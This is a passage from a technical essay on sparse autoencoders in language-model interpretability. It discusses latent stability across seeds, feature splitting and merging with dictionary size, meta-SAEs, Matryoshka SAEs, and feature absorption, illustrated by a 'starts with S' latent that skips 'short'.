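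Other comparisons show that the result depends on the test. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly more readable latents in a trained billion-parameter Pythia model than in a random one. The trained model did much better when a classifier had to recognise concepts from a few latents. Part of that difference was already present in the raw activations, where classifiers reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in the raw dimensions of activations, without an SAE, and found only one across untrained versions of three models. That feature, in Mistral 7B, grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

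A readable label is not enough to support predictions about untested inputs, since "grue" also has a clear definition. The network may also use a group whose label is unreadable, because people may lack a word for what the inputs have in common.

### Reappearance across seeds

Another way to test a latent is to train the SAE again from a different seed and see whether the latent comes back. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent $i$ in one dictionary by comparing its decoder direction $d_i$ with all the directions $d_j^{(s)}$ in each of $N$ other dictionaries:

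$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j^{(s)}) \ge 0.7\}.$$

A latent counts as stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contain a close match to it, and as unstable if at most 5% do. In the main experiments on GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, about half the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

They then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, and most reappeared in almost none of the other dictionaries. This contrast with the trained model held over a wide range of cosine-similarity cut-offs. Yet the automatic labels for the random model's latents could get high scores. Gerasimov and colleagues call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis seemed to find activity in a dead salmon.

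Whether latents reappeared across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, while readable labels did not. The paper doesn't establish why the random network's latents were unstable. One possible reason is that many of them stood for single tokens, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents, so each seed could have produced latents for a different set of tokens. If so, each group would have an obvious common property, but which groups a dictionary included would be largely arbitrary.

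A latent that reappears is less likely to be an accident of the seed, but the network may still not use it. An analyst who always described a layer by its neurons' axes would get the same dictionary every time, whether or not those axes meant anything. SAEs with different seeds also share a loss and usually the same training text, so a bias from either can reappear in all of them. The test compares only decoder directions, and Suvorikova and colleagues proved that these can match when the firing sets don't. Anyone relying on a group would also need to check that its inputs stay together across seeds.

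Evidence that a network uses a latent has to come from what the network does with its activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how strongly the latents after a step of the network's computation depend on each latent before it. In trained networks, each latent affected fewer later ones than in random networks, which suggests that the dictionaries had captured some of the learned computation. Ordinary SAEs showed a smaller difference. But this measure applies to whole dictionaries, and a dictionary can score well while containing many latents that the network doesn't use.

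## Dictionaries of different sizes: coloured shapes and "Einstein"

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its number of latents, and the network does not determine this number. Bricken and colleagues compared their dictionaries of different sizes and reported feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broad one.

One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent seemed to fire on every base64 token. In a dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode into ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. A base64 token made of letters and one made of digits therefore share a base64 latent in the smallest dictionary, but may share none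 in the larger ones.

The narrower groups match differences in the model's predictions. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of almost the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. Bricken and colleagues believe the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, causes this. It normally puts two neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is usually followed by something else.

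This kind of splitting divides a group into narrower ones. An analyst with the larger dictionary can recover the broad group by counting an input as base64 whenever any of the three latents fires, but an analyst with only the smaller dictionary can't recover the narrower groups. If a model has passed tests only on base64 digits, that result extends to base64 letters under the smaller dictionary, but not under the larger one unless the analyst merges the latents first.

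Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited number of latents would return an idealised set of "true features". A smaller dictionary would then describe roughly the same things in less detail, and choosing the correct size would matter less than it seems. But in their comparisons, latents merged as well as split as the dictionary grew. A merged latent doesn't just subdivide an earlier group, so the latents didn't form a simple tree in which each broad one divides into narrower ones.

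### Six latents or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why latents might merge. A network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input is one coloured shape. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

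The standard loss favours the nine. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is

$$x = d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}.$$

The six-latent dictionary rebuilds $x$ exactly with two active latents, each of strength 1. The nine-latent dictionary rebuilds it exactly with one latent, which has direction $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$ and strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A penalty on the sum of strengths is therefore 2 for the six-latent dictionary and 1.41 for the nine-latent one, and a penalty on the number of active latents is 2 and 1 respectively. The loss of a TopK SAE with $k=2$ is the same for both dictionaries, because it has no such penalty and both reconstructions are exact. With $k=1$, the six-latent dictionary must drop either the colour or the shape, which gives a squared error of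 1.

The combined latents outnumber the separate ones they replace, but sometimes only slightly. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses an example with two shapes and three colours, where six combined latents replace five separate ones. The difference grows quickly with more values or properties. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones, and adding ten sizes raises those numbers to 30 and 1,000. Combined latents are therefore more likely in large dictionaries, which have room for them.

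The choice changes which inputs count as alike.

| Pair of inputs | Shared latent, six-latent dictionary | Shared latent, nine-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square, blue circle | blue | none |
| Blue square, red square | square | none |
| Blue square, red circle | none | none |

Each coloured shape shares a latent with four of the other eight when colour and shape have separate latents, but with none of them when each latent stands for a combination of colour and shape.

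In this example, we can still define each dictionary's groups using the other's. An input is blue if it is a blue circle, a blue square or a blue triangle, and it is a blue square if it is both blue and a square. But to recover the colours and shapes from the nine combined groups, we need to know which ones to merge. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine groups, only six give a colour or a shape.

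The decoder directions help with this choice, but the firing sets don't, because no two of the nine overlap. "Red circle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share the red direction, while "red circle" and "green square" have a similarity of 0. The six correct trios are exactly those in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The dictionary still contains information about colour, but an analyst who looks only at which latents fire together will miss it.

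### How much three tests cover

Suppose someone tests a model on a red circle, a green square and a blue triangle.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | tested | | |
| **Green** | | tested | |
| **Blue** | | | tested |

The three tests include every row and every column, so all six separate latents have fired at least once, and coverage of that dictionary is 100 percent. The tests fill only three of the nine cells, so six of the nine combined latents have never fired, and coverage of the combined dictionary is 33 percent.

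If the model passes all three tests, the six-latent dictionary gives some reason to expect it to pass on a blue square, since it has passed on something blue and on a square, while the nine-latent dictionary gives none. A model that failed on everything blue would have failed one of the tests, but one that failed only on blue squares would have passed them all, and the six-latent dictionary would have shown no gap in the testing.

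The better count to use depends on whether the model's behaviour can be predicted from colour and shape separately. Even if the layer under study represents them separately, later layers may respond to a particular combination. Counting combinations is safer, but it soon becomes impractical. With ten colours and ten shapes, ten well-chosen tests would cover all 20 separate latents but only 10 of the 100 combined ones.

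### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units of analysis. A list of such units would have to be the only correct one (unique), leave nothing out (complete), and contain no unit that breaks down into simpler ones (atomic).

SAE stitching tests for completeness by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, it has supplied missing information and is called a novel latent. If adding it makes them worse, the dictionary now includes the same information twice. This kind is called a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

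Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity. A latent in the larger dictionary counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller one. They chose this threshold because, when they added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 latents to one of 768, those below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and those above it tended to increase it.

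Leask and colleagues applied the method to eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43 percent) were novel compared with those in the smallest. Adding all the novel latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of the latents had a match above 0.7, so most of the novelty is probably due to the difference in size.

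One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's mean squared error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere, a gap of 0.59. The larger dictionary's gap is 0.29. The smaller dictionary evidently leaves out something about these inputs.

A missing group creates a different problem for testing than a broad group does. The 768-latent dictionary has no entry for "make sure", so someone using it to check coverage could test every latent without including the phrase. Splitting the existing groups more finely wouldn't necessarily help, because inputs containing the phrase may be scattered among unrelated groups.

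Leask and colleagues replaced the reconstruction latents by linking latents from the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, then swapping each linked set as a unit. This almost always reduced the average number of active latents. Some sets showed ordinary splitting, where one latent in the smaller dictionary was linked to two in the larger. But some latents in the larger dictionary were similar to several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would be to both "blue" and "square".

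The method also worked on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the best threshold was 0.4 instead of 0.7. The number of novel latents therefore depends partly on a cut-off that researchers must adjust for each model. The method compares latents by their directions, not by when they fire, but the two kinds of similarity agreed well in the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 among pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.5.

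### Taking "Einstein" apart

To find out whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Its training data were the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. It rebuilt each direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few entries from a shorter list:

$$d_i \approx \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j + b.$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of meta-latent $j$, $g_{ij}$ is how strongly it contributes to latent $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent, explained 55 percent of the variance in the original directions.

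One latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Most of these relate to Einstein himself, but the last comes from the spelling of his name. The meta-latents for the Android operating system latent include mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities.

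To check whether such breakdowns make sense in general, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary combine directions that a small dictionary lists separately.

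This could affect how we group three texts, one each about Einstein, Marie Curie and Angela Merkel. If the dictionary has latents for "scientist", "German" and "famous person", Einstein shares two with Curie and two with Merkel, while Curie and Merkel share one. If it has only a separate latent for each person, the texts share none, and a good test result on Einstein gives no reason to expect one on Curie. A real dictionary could contain both "scientist" and "Einstein", but the "scientist" latent might then stay off on texts about Einstein, which is called feature absorption.

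The breakdown of "Einstein" doesn't show that the network builds Einstein out of these parts. Across the dictionary, 45 percent of the variance in the directions is unexplained, and some of it could be specific to each latent. A network may also need to treat Einstein as one thing, for instance to complete a sentence about relativity. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts that "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary entry, but objects to using mixed latents to change a model's behaviour, because strengthening such a latent also strengthens everything mixed into it.

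Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique, complete and atomic list of features, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones combine them. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Whether the broad groups return

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most direct reply. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$ "atoms". It proves that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variation in strength, no well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

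The coloured-shapes example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it isn't a counterexample, even though the nine combined latents use one active entry where the separate latents use two. Nothing in the example is both red and blue, and every colour has the same strength. If a pale blue square has the activation $0.3\,d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$, the "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of about 0.25, while the separate latents can still rebuild the activation exactly. So combined latents work best when the parts vary little in strength and the possible combinations are few enough to list.

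Peng and colleagues make the same point with an invented word. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

They predict from the theory that dictionaries with suitable sparsity recover the most common atoms first, and that larger dictionaries keep these atoms and add rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a threshold of 0.7. When they compared activations instead of directions, 60 percent matched for one model and 66 percent for the other.

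These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who studied what a larger dictionary adds rather than how much of the smaller one survives. About 2,900 latents from the smaller dictionary persist in the larger one, but they make up only 2 percent of its 131,072 latents. The comparison still shows that, at least in embedding models, a substantial share of the groups in a small dictionary are not accidents of its size. Nobody has yet shown the same for residual streams, and Peng and colleagues call this a natural next step.

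They also predict that a broad group can disappear as a dictionary grows and later return. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one latent on this subject learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". With room for three, it can learn all the atoms. A text about a dog and a text about a cat would share a latent in the small dictionary, none in the medium one, and the "pet" latent in the large one.

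In one of the embedding models, this happened with words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the fraction of words on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired.

| Dictionary size | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

However, the number of active latents per text also rose, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, an analyst could change which words count as alike by changing only the number of active latents.

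*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about dictionaries of unlimited size. It analyses SAEs with a penalty on the sum of strengths and proves that in the best solutions, no latent fires only while another is active. A latent for base64 digits would fire only while a latent for all base64 text was active, so the best solutions can't include both. The loss would therefore split base64 even if the network represented both the general category and its subdivisions, so feature splitting isn't evidence that networks lack general categories.

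Dorrell also shows that widening such a dictionary makes its categories narrower until every ray of data has its own latent. A ray contains all the activations that point in the same direction, whatever their length. At that limit, nearly every group would be too narrow to support a prediction about a new input. Such groups would be very different from the "true features" that Bricken and colleagues hoped for, although reaching the limit requires dictionaries far wider than any in use.

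The two theories disagree partly because they assume different rules for sparsity. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at the right value, so using fewer brings no reward. A penalty on strengths always rewards a description with lower total strength, as it does with the nine combined latents. But nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real network, and one number may not suit every input.

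Experiments with known answers don't point to one simple setting either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested a small network whose tasks limit how many meaningful features it can have. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a very weak penalty the number kept growing, and a very strong penalty suppressed the features altogether. So too little pressure towards sparsity, as well as too much, can cause splitting.

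In practice, larger dictionaries also group inputs less reliably. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a latent fires on new texts that resemble those known to activate it. In a set of SAEs for Gemma models, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of similar texts that a latent missed roughly doubled. A group in the larger dictionary may have a more precise label, but it is more likely to leave out an input that seems to fit.

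### Changing the loss instead of the size

Another response is to train a dictionary that keeps broad and narrow groups together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by nesting smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, like Russian dolls. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

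$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2.$$

In their main experiment, $\mathcal{M}$ contained five dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 latents had to rebuild every activation as well as they could without the later ones, so they had to cover widely shared properties. Later latents could add detail but couldn't replace these general latents. In the coloured-shapes example, the first six latents could rebuild every input if they represented the three colours and three shapes. If they instead represented six of the nine colour-shape combinations, three inputs would have no latent of their own.

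On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the nested dictionary needed one latent for each first letter of a word, while a comparable ordinary SAE spread this information over three. The nested version explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary one. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large dictionaries come from the training objective and are not fundamental limits. Their solution adds a preference for general groups. This may be sensible, but the researchers chose it, and it doesn't show which groups the network uses.

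Levinson keeps the dictionary size fixed and penalises latents that a meta-SAE can easily rebuild. The main SAE and the meta-SAE take turns training, so each latent's direction moves away from the meta-SAE's current breakdown of it. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5 percent and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, only 51.6 percent of matched latents scored higher than before. With a much stronger penalty, the correlation rose instead.

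An ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which fired on both "it was too hot" and "me too". An SAE of the same size trained with the new loss had separate latents for the two meanings. The loss included a penalty meant to make latents less composite, and in this case it produced narrower groups, whereas nesting preserves broad ones.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. When they used single latents to classify texts in eight datasets, the best size varied by dataset. This advice is practical when the correct answers are known. Someone predicting a model's behaviour on untested inputs doesn't have those answers, but can hide some of the existing test results and see which dictionary predicts them best. In the coloured-shapes example, adding a blue square to the tests would give some evidence about whether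 results on "blue" and "square" carry over to the combination, but five combinations would remain untested.

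## A latent for "starts with S" that skips "short"

In feature absorption, a broad latent remains in the dictionary but doesn't fire on inputs where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it through spelling. Spelling works well because anyone can list the tokens that start with S and compare them with the tokens a latent fires on, whereas nobody can write such a list for a theme like kindness.

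They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "mirth has the first letter: M", then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to detect whether the new word started with that letter from the activation at that word. They then looked for latents that did the same job in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

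In one of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of tokens it fires on that start with S) and recall (the share of S tokens it fires on), was 0.81. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a first letter if its F1 score is above 0.4.

In a sample list of S words, latent 6510 fired on every word except "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired on that word instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does for other words.

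### Two ablations

To test whether the model relies on this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero, which is called ablation, and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l.$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score for answering with letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" had an effect of more than 6 on this measure, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

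Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", so this result alone doesn't show which part of it matters for spelling. The researchers therefore removed the part of its decoder direction along the probe's direction and ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared, which suggests that the model's answer depended on the removed part, even though a cosine similarity of 0.12 means that part made up only about 1.4 percent of the direction's squared length.

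So the model represents "short" as a word that starts with S. In the dictionary, this information is in latent 1085, and an analyst who looks only at latent 6510 would miss it.

### Why the loss rewards the exception

Suppose $p$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ is the direction for "short", and that they are perpendicular unit vectors. An ordinary S word has activation $p$, and "short" has activation $p + c$. A dictionary could have separate latents for $p$ and $c$, or it could replace the one for $c$ with a merged latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$.

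| Input | Separate latents: active latents and total strength | Merged latent: active latents and total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Another S word, $p$ | one, 1 | one, 1 |
| "short", $p+c$ | two, 2 | one, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly, but the merged latent gives a lower sparsity penalty. The reduction is the same as for "blue square", but here the dictionary must keep the general latent to reconstruct most S words. That latent has to stay off on "short", since otherwise the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. An encoder row of $p - c$ keeps it off there, because the row's inner product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$.

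Chanin and colleagues prove that partial versions of this arrangement also pay. They let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder rows $p - \delta c$ and $c$, and decoder directions $p$ and $c + \delta p$. On "short", the general latent fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the specific one with strength 1, which gives

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If "short" appears with probability $q$ and other S words with probability $r$, the expected sum of strengths is

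$$q(2-\delta) + r.$$

Each increase in $\delta$ lowers this penalty, however rare "short" is. Under full absorption, the penalty on "short" is 1 rather than 1.41 because the proof allows decoder directions longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty on "short" is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which also falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases.

The proof compares only solutions of this form, so it doesn't show that training must end in one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to explaining why training might stop there. It connects absorption in hierarchies of concepts with partial minima, which are solutions that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder. In its example, one latent fires only on Border Collies and another on the three other dog breeds.

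### An experiment with known features

Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations. They built these activations from four features they had chosen, with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present 25 percent of the time and the other three 5 percent each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each.

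The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only with feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. Features 2 and 3 kept their own latents. This is strong evidence that the hierarchy caused the absorption, because nothing else in the data had changed.

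In real networks, features vary in strength. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of feature 0, its latent usually still fired alongside feature 1, but weakly. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and switched off when feature 0 fell to 0.75. A merged latent can only add $p$ and $c$ in a fixed ratio, so the general latent makes up the difference. They call this partial absorption, and also found it when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5 percent of cases.

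Absorption doesn't require a penalty on strengths either. It also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which instead limits the average number of active latents per input. Under this limit, describing "short" with one latent instead of two allows another latent to be active, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for each letter. A letter can have more than one because of ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, for example, one latent fires on words that start with a capital L and another on words that start with a lowercase l. They therefore count an additional latent as a main latent if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

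They next collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. For each word, they estimate the effect of ablating each active latent. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

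The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples. They say that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well as 1.0, as would nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05. The metric probably underestimates the rate, because it leaves out words on which a main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the missing direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating a latent at the original word has little effect.

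*SAEBench* changed the metric to cover these cases. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. If the main latents contribute $M$ and the absorbing ones contribute $A$, the score for a word is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If the main latent supplies 0.2 of the direction and other latents supply 0.8, the score is 0.8, while the original metric would count no absorption. The new version works in every layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbing latent. With the default settings, any other latent that adds a positive amount can count, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap between directions.

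Both versions test only first letters, and absorption may be more or less common for other properties. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It counts absorption as full only if the main latents are essentially off and one other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the direction. Rates from these tests are not directly comparable.

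A latent can also miss a word for reasons other than absorption. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the share of a letter's words that the main latent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate, so low recall alone is poor evidence of absorption. Counting only the misses where another latent associated with the letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95.

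### Dictionary size and sparsity

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. A larger dictionary has room for latents as specific as "short", and a stricter limit on active latents makes it more useful to represent "short" with one latent instead of two.

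Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but makes first-letter latents less precise. In Gemma Scope, these latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents. In SAEs with many active latents, they had low precision and high recall, so they missed fewer S words but fired on more words that start with other letters. No SAE matched the probes. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that smaller dictionaries have their own drawback, because correlated features break narrow SAEs.

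*SAEBench* compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that absorption increased with size in every architecture it tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption tracked dictionary size less consistently in the embedding models of Peng and colleagues, where the "starts with a" latent recovered in the largest dictionary. They also used correlations between activations to find 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in one dictionary of 131,072. A large dictionary can evidently keep many general latents alongside specific ones, at least when enough latents can be active at once.

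### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one, change the loss so that absorption no longer lowers it. Suppose the latent for $p$ belongs to the smallest dictionary, while every latent specific to "short" belongs only to a larger one. If the $p$ latent stays off on "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is $\lVert p + c\rVert^2 = 2$. If it fires with strength 1, the error is $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 1$. The loss is therefore lower when the $p$ latent fires, and the latent specific to "short" then only has to supply $c$.

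Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma-2-2B and measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They also give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

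Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50 percent longer, and the reconstructions were slightly less accurate. Nesting also does not prevent absorption when the general and specific latents first appear in the same nested dictionary. Consistent with this, absorption increased with three nested dictionaries instead of five. With ten, it fell slightly, but the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well and the latents were harder to interpret. *SAEBench* reports that Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other designs once more than 200 latents are active on average.

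Some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first appeared. Bussmann and colleagues also reported better scores on SCR and TPP, which test how cleanly switching off latents removes a concept. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores can get worse as an SAE trains, and recommends against using them. Most of the other metrics he examined couldn't reliably separate similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, because scores varied too much between training runs. He didn't examine the absorption metric, which diagnoses one specific fault. A difference as large as 0.05 against 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, but small differences between newer remedies aren't reliable without repeated training runs.

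One newer remedy, *C²R* (2026), penalises splitting and absorption through the latents' activations across samples. An earlier method, OrtSAE, constrains the decoder directions instead, and *C²R* reports that combining the two works better. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones reappear in another training run.

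### The resemblance to grue

The natural label for latent 6510 is "starts with S". A more accurate one is "starts with S and is not 'short'", although an F1 score of 0.81 means the latent makes other mistakes too. A set of S words that doesn't include "short" fits both labels, just as emeralds examined before $t$ fit both "green" and "grue".

The exception is easy to miss because labels usually come from the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short", so "short" can't be the word that activates it in any of those texts, and adding more texts chosen the same way wouldn't change that.

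A random sample of S words can reveal the exception, but the sample may have to be large. If a latent misses 5 percent of S words, a sample of 20 has about a 36 percent chance of containing none of the missed words, and the sample must reach 59 words to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the latent misses only one word in 1,000, the sample must reach about 3,000.

Goodman's point about definitions applies here too. We can define the latent's group as the S words without "short", or the S words as the latent's group plus "short", but neither definition shows which group the network uses. The second ablation provides evidence beyond these definitions, because the model needs the same direction $p$ to spell "short" as it uses for other S words. The researchers found $p$ by training a probe on the human category "starts with S", but their labels didn't guarantee that removing $p$ from latent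 1085 would affect the model's answer.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes a latent for S that misses some words on which a latent for "st" fires. The paper treats the two as overlapping concepts rather than a general concept and a special case of it, and notes that the absorption rate depends on a human label for the general concept. Among 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, it found none that fired only where the general latent also fired. This is weak evidence about the network, because a latent that fires in place of another must fire on some inputs where the other doesn't. But the paper is right about the label, since without "starts with S" there would be no reason to call the missing words exceptions.

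The exception for "short" has a known cause that researchers can look for, unlike the change at $t$ in the definition of grue. In the toy experiment, the general latent's encoder row had a negative component along the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder direction had a positive component along the general feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, though it could have other causes. No emerald examined before $t$ has a comparable sign of what colour later emeralds will be.

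For spelling, an analyst can also list the S words that the probe detects and latent 6510 misses, see which other latents fire on them, and add those words back to the group. This is much harder for a property like deception, because nobody has a complete list of deceptive texts. Someone who treats an inactive "deception" latent as a sign of honesty could miss the cases that a more specific latent has absorbed. A probe could help find those cases, but only if it detects the kinds of deception that the latent misses.

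## The same dictionary trained again from another seed

An SAE with a larger dictionary or a stricter limit on active latents has a different task, so it may well group inputs differently. A new seed changes the SAE's random starting weights but not its task, and those weights contain no information about the network under study. If SAEs trained from two seeds group the inputs differently, the difference comes from their training and not from the network.

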